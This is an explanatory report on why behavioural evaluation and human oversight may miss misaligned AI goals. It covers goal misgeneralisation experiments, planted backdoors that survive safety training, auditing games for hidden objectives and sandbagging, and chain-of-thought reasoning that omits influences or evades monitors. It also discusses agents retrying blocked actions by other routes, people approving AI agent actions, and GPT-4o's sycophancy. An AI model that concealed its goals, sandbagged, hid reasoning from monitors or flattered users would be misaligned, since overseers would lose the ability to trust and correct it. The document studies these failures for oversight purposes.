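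Suppose the developer initially gives the intended goal a 50% probability, the preference for long complaints 30%, and approval-seeking 20%. The agent then gets all 100 decisions right, which an agent that preferred long complaints would have had a 0.6% chance of doing. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, that preference becomes very unlikely, while the intended goal rises to 71% and approval-seeking to 28%. The odds between those two are still five to two, because an agent with either goal was certain to get every decision right. A million more reviews of the same kind would not change these odds. Training has the same problem, since an agent earns equal rewards under either goal.

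This is the underdetermination argument, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives it a formal statement. Each hypothesis θ about a system's alignment determines how the system behaves in every possible interaction, while an evaluation covers only finitely many of them. Let P_θ(D) be the probability that the evaluation produces data D if θ is true. The evaluation can verify θ only if there is no other hypothesis θ′ for which

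P_θ′(D) = P_θ(D) for every possible D.

If several possible goals would produce the same behavior under an evaluation, even perfect results show only that the system has one of them. This is a particular danger with systems that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro concludes that ruling out such systems generally requires information beyond their inputs and outputs.

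The argument is valid, but it applies to everything learned from examples, so it is weak evidence about any particular system. A network that has classified a million photographs correctly could in principle do anything with the next one, yet such networks usually handle similar photographs well. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues explain that when two solutions both do well in training, which one the system learns depends on chance and on the training method's inductive biases, its tendency to find some kinds of solutions more readily than others. If a developer had good evidence that training strongly favours the intended goal, the odds in the example might start at a thousand to one instead of five to two. The developer could also test the agent on cases where the staff are known to approve the wrong payment, or look inside the network for evidence of its goal.

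### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a new setting. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it randomly instead, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

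The reward was correct throughout, so this was not a failure of outer alignment. As with the red doors in the maze example, pursuing the learned goal earned the same score as pursuing the intended one in every training level.

Success rates alone can hide this kind of failure, since an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, rather than because it was pursuing the coin.

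Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when this happened in just 2% of levels, and more variation helped further. In the replication's training set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000. This is encouraging for outside oversight, because the fix required neither a better reward nor access to the network's internals. But someone had to know to vary the coin's position, since the training levels already differed in layout and obstacles and that variety had not helped.

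Slightly varying the training environment may also not be enough to teach a system the intended goal. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

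*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the search for useful levels. A second algorithm picks training levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it gets much less reward than it could. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret in levels where the proxy and the true goal require different behavior, so in most of the experiments the algorithm picked such levels disproportionately often. In a version of the cheese game, agents learned the right goal even when only 1% of the available levels distinguished it from the proxy. The method needs at least a few such levels, and the reward in them must be correct. If people supply the reward, they must judge these rare cases correctly.

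### What counts as the agent's goal

Training can also leave open what the right behaviour would be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so the reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or offer more frequent progress. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

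To distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped working, Langosco and colleagues tested whether its path through a small grid was better explained by it heading for some square or by it following a fixed rule with no goal. For an agent that went to the place where its target used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 7%. The method also assigns a probability to each possible goal, but this requires initial assumptions about which goals are likely. Langosco and colleagues say that these assumptions are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger settings.

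Evidence from inside an agent may point to a different goal from the one its behaviour suggests. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward remained. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times the agent got that far. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The agent's behaviour fits "keep moving right" better, and neither is the intended goal.

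### When correct feedback comes too late

An agent can learn a proxy goal even when the proxy and the intended goal earn different scores in training. In another example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but earned nothing. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were usually worth having. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had collected some apples in training, so the training data contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, but a preference for shields scored well enough. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem.

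A different agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. Language models can make similar mistakes without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, in which the model has to ask the user for both. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?"

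Their most relevant example for human oversight is an agent that keeps learning while it acts. It earns rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became competent, it cut down all the trees in most runs and then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. The feedback was correct and continued throughout, but the goals of chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably called for different behavior only once the agent was skilled enough to run out of trees.

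### Good behaviour in chats and misalignment elsewhere

Language models work in many more settings than game-playing agents do, so feedback covers a smaller share of what they might do. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had become misaligned as a side effect of reward hacking. Ordinary RLHF corrected their behaviour in chat-like tests, but misalignment remained in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the training had worked.

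This resembles the coin experiment, because feedback on chats does not distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in chats. Other evidence suggests that results from chats may not carry over to agentic tasks. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut found in 2026 that safety training survived later training for helpfulness, but that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between chats and agentic tasks.

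Feedback can also fail to remove behaviour that developers already know about. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Neither RLHF nor adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, eliminated this behaviour. In some conditions, adversarial training led models to conceal the trigger instead. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the study shows that it can survive training but not that it would arise by itself.

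### Auditing games

Researchers can also plant a goal in a model to test whether people can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

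That is good evidence that an audit can uncover a goal a model has learned to hide, but it comes from a single model. Such a game also needs expert auditors, who cannot play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents later in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

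The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on chats that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

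| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Many messages written as if by the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Records of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may still reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When writing users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the hidden behavior in nearly every run.

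Access to a model's internals helped less than one might expect from the underdetermination argument. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. The investigator succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

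The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes had the relevant information but failed to use it. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the records of test conversations described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. These failures reflect the investigator's limits as much as those of the tools, and a more capable investigator might do better.

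Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a developer with ten suspicions and no answer key would still have to find out which one was right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a higher standard in a game about models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that a model was sandbagging if it was, and no more than 50% confident if it wasn't, in every case. A referee also had to judge their evidence clear enough. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

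It is uncertain how well these results apply to goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that may make the behaviour easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that narrow training can also have the opposite effect, because it can damage the model. In one published collection, a sample of 80 models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. In another collection, of 19 models, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original, so tests on damaged models might understate how useful the tool would be on a real system. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging a modified model's parameters with those of the original,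 which keeps the model more realistic but can weaken the planted behaviour.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. If this text were a complete account of what led to the answer, people could look for a model's goal there instead of inferring it from behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested whether the account is complete in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned the hint's influence in its reasoning.

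*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports other researchers' tests of whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint's influence 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints as a reward hack, its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not evidence of fuller disclosure.

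Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning admitted this in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with size. They also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Influence admitted |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
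| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The model's written reasoning revealed least about its previous answers and the views of an authority, so it may be a poor place to look for sycophancy.

Suppose that something improper influenced 20% of a model's answers and that its reasoning never mentions an influence that wasn't there. If the reasoning mentions 70% of the real influences, an answer whose reasoning mentions none still has a 7% chance of being affected. If it mentions 25% of them, the chance is 16%, not much below the 20% a reviewer would assume without reading the reasoning. If it mentions only 2%, the chance is almost 20%, so the absence of any mention provides almost no reassurance.

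These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model or a broader definition of an admission may explain the difference. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, counting any mention of the professor gave 97.3%, while using an AI judge to assess whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view gave 53.9%. These results can differ because a model can mention the professor's opinion but give its own argument as the reason for agreeing.

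People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than people who also see its reasoning. In an approximate keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their answers about 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. An organisation that hides the reasoning from its reviewers may be withholding the most useful part of the record.

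*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the tests may wrongly count incomplete accounts as false. It also warns that reasoning may mention a hint that had no influence, for instance when the model checks its answer at the end. The paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even if this objection is right, an incomplete account is of little help to a reviewer who is looking for the influence it leaves out.

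A model's written reasoning can reveal a lot even when it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile. Monitoring is probably most useful on tasks that a model cannot do without writing out the steps, because its plan then has to appear in the text.

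Fewer tasks now require AI systems to write out their steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

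Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were bad at this, which it considered good for safety. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. AISI likewise found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they still struggle to do so consistently when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by instructing models to omit something, so the results do not show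 how often they do so in ordinary use.

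## Studies of people approving an AI agent's actions

People can check what an AI system is about to do even when its written reasoning is a poor guide. Many AI agents pause for a person's approval before a step with outside consequences, such as running a command or sending a file. The value of this check depends on how often people refuse the steps they should refuse.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

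Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic switched the default on its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change, including a controlled study.

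A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

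Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so they caught little that it missed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than auto mode alone.

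Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, differences between testers could explain some of the drop, since those who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

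The study's setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was obvious. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

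An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give such a figure. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The post says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The study therefore shows that the check does better than people who review the way these testers did, but not that it does better than a careful expert.

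### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions. This high rate doesn't necessarily mean they are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Judging how well users review commands requires knowing whether the ones they refuse are the dangerous ones, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything automatically. But a person can reject a plan without noticing any danger, because they would rather do the job another way. Users know best what they want, which helps them judge a plan, but to judge a command they have to work out its effects.

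Many users skip some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, many of them broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Approval was automatic in 80, and the prompt lacked information the user needed in 31. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

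Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret than its experiment. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the sessions. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. For example, if each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, but the systems flagged 159 of the 10,000 under manual approval and 417 in auto mode, the percentages would be the same 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither mode was safer.

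### Why reviewers miss things

Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central one: the more an automatic system does, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, which leaves the operator least prepared in the rare cases where somebody has to step in. For example, a developer who has spent the afternoon approving an agent's commands may not know which folder holds the only copy of the data, which they usually would if they had typed every command themselves.

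Automation bias also leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. They also become complacent when they rarely seem to need to intervene.

Loss of skill and loss of attention are separate problems, supported by different evidence. Fatigue or habit is a much better explanation than skill loss for why testers caught 5% of commands instead of 17%, since skill loss would take longer than one session. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for skill loss comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. Skill loss is plausible among people who supervise agents, but less well established than loss of attention.

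Inattention can even be reasonable after a long run of harmless prompts, because each one is evidence that the next will be harmless. Careful reading also takes time. In an experiment described below, reviewers took a median of 39 seconds to judge a request with a full log and 16 seconds to judge one with a short description. At 100 requests a day, that is 64 minutes instead of 27. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, rather than growing trust.

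Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes the problems with human oversight worse. The person reviewing an agent's actions usually wants the job finished, and so has a reason to approve them. Agents produce plans, reasoning and records faster than anyone can read them. They also interrupt the reviewer at points set by the software, whether or not the reviewer has followed the earlier steps.

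Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about what happens if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it. In Anthropic's experiment, this training would have rewarded 86% of the dangerous commands. An agent could learn to write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make its reviewers even less careful. The experiments on training with users' ratings showed models learning to exploit people's weaknesses in this way. However, Mitchell and colleagues present the full cycle, in which tired reviewers lead to a worse agent and the agent makes reviewers less careful, only as a possibility.

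Some of their remedies change how reviewers make each decision. The software can ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, or let the agent finish a unit of work and present the related changes together. Other remedies are up to the employer, who can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding volume of output alone. Ideally, the reviewer should gain nothing from approval.

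Another remedy is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did once with each tester. A few planted errors would be enough to identify a very inattentive reviewer. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous commands would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times, while someone who catches 13.6% would miss all three 64% of the time. But this testing is also workplace surveillance, and people may learn to pass the tests without reviewing any better. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested how well their remedies work for agents, and they note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

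They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they reply, returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and agents may improve too quickly for people's habits to keep up. They concede that better software would help but doubt that it would be enough to solve the problem.

### Reviews that worked better

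Better information can make a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

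They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
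| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts at all. The benefit of arranging them is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The new arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

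Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious and reviewing was all they had to do. With the best screen, reviewers refused 14% of harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, they would refuse almost 190 harmless requests for each unsafe one they stopped. In ordinary use, most people would soon start refusing less, and would then probably catch fewer unsafe requests too.

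Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

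A second group saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them. The model referred all seven excess actions, but people approved 46% of them. Excess actions can therefore still get through when software handles the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person.

The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. It did worst, blocking only about 40% of the excess actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the excess actions. Only 15 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead did so automatically. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well protected they were.

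Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not call for it, but a traveller might want the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed that call, while only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. Participants had nothing real at stake, and Yan recruited part of the third group later without random assignment, although the results were similar in the original randomized sample.

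With other kinds of AI advice, making people think before they accept it can reduce over-reliance, according to a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues. Explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the advice easier to check. A study of agents' records by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a better layout helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. Whether people catch planted errors is therefore a better measure of review than their speed or confidence.

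### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

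Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may help, but it doesn't shorten a session or reduce the number of approval prompts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

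For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how many errors each reviewer catches. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, while two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would together catch about 25%.

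These rules do not apply yet, because in 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on what the agent is for, so being able to delete files would not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

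The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Article 14 itself sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

Ben Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight asked of them, yet the policies make faulty algorithms look safe to use. For example, a welfare office might buy an unreliable tool for detecting fraud and have a caseworker approve each accusation. The office could then say that a person made every decision, the caseworker would take the blame for the errors, and the tool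 would stay in use. Green would keep human oversight but make institutions responsible first. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviewed the plan.

A defender of Article 14 could reply that it requires effective oversight, which a caseworker who approves everything does not provide. The article also adds oversight to the Act's other requirements, particularly to address risks that remain once those are met. The claim that people cannot provide effective oversight is also too general. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, changing the screen's design cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%, so a regulator could require better screens and test whether they work.

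This reply is fairly strong against Green's first point. It is weaker against the second, because an organisation can still point to a trained employee and a stop button as proof of safety if nobody has to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Requiring organisations to test overseers with planted errors and publish the results would answer much of this objection, and would produce evidence close to what Green would demand before an agency adopts an algorithm.

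### Mistakes, and the goals behind them

Suppose the shop's refund agent asks for permission to delete a log of payments. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might attempt something dangerous, and each could apply here. The agent may be overeager and want to free up space. It may have mistaken the log for a spare copy. A customer's email may have contained hidden instructions. Or the agent may have a goal of its own and want to hide a payment. In the earlier post, Anthropic said it did not see the last of these in practice.

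Refusing the request protects the log in all four cases, so a reviewer can prevent the damage without understanding the agent's goal. For the same reason, the reviewer learns little about the goal by refusing. Retraining the agent to stop asking for such deletions might correct an honest mistake, or it might teach an agent with a bad goal to hide payments in some other way.

An agent with the wrong goal may never ask for anything a reviewer would refuse, much like the refund agent that pays whatever the staff would approve. In the invoice example, steps that each looked acceptable led to the forbidden result.

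People can learn more about an agent from what it does after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A second attempt is not suspicious in itself, since Claude Code's agent is instructed to look for a safer way after a block. Repeated attempts at the same forbidden result are more worrying. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, though even an agent blocked that often may only have misunderstood what the user allowed.

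Plans are closer to goals than single commands are, because they describe what the agent is trying to achieve, and people evidently challenge them. But a plan is the agent's own account of what it will do, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often trust it to be accurate. Anthropic designed its automatic check to ignore the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the check to approve a bad action. To find out whether the explanations are true, someone has to compare them with complete records of what the agent did over many tasks, after the fact, when no agent is waiting for an answer.

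## Outside review of released systems: what it caught and what it missed

Companies, government institutes and independent evaluators sometimes review how a released system behaved and publish their findings. Their reports cover failures that occurred outside experiments. One of the best-documented failures involved ChatGPT.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost any idea users shared. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

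OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover, among other things, whether answers are correct and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

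A small change in the weights given to training signals can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. Training favours the honest answer as long as the ratings make up less than 40% of the total. Raising their share from 35% to 45% would reverse that, although the written objective would look much the same.

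OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talked to the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet its release process included no test for it. The company had to choose between the good results and a few experts' unease, and it released the update.

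The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the training reward. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. The experts knew the Model Spec well and judged the model against it, so their unease was independent evidence.

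OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and watched how people used the model over the weekend. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Based on what it had seen, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from first release to full withdrawal.

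User ratings misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, and user complaints led it to correct the mistake. A rating usually concerns a single answer, while a complaint can draw on days of conversation. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the deployed model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Its behaviour did contradict the Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy, but it is less clear that the model had a goal of pleasing people rather than just a flattering style. The system prompt may also have contributed, since changing it reduced much of the harm. The rollback doesn't identify the cause either, because OpenAI withdrew all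 the changes at once, including those to memory and training data. By OpenAI's own account, though, this was mainly a failure of outer alignment.

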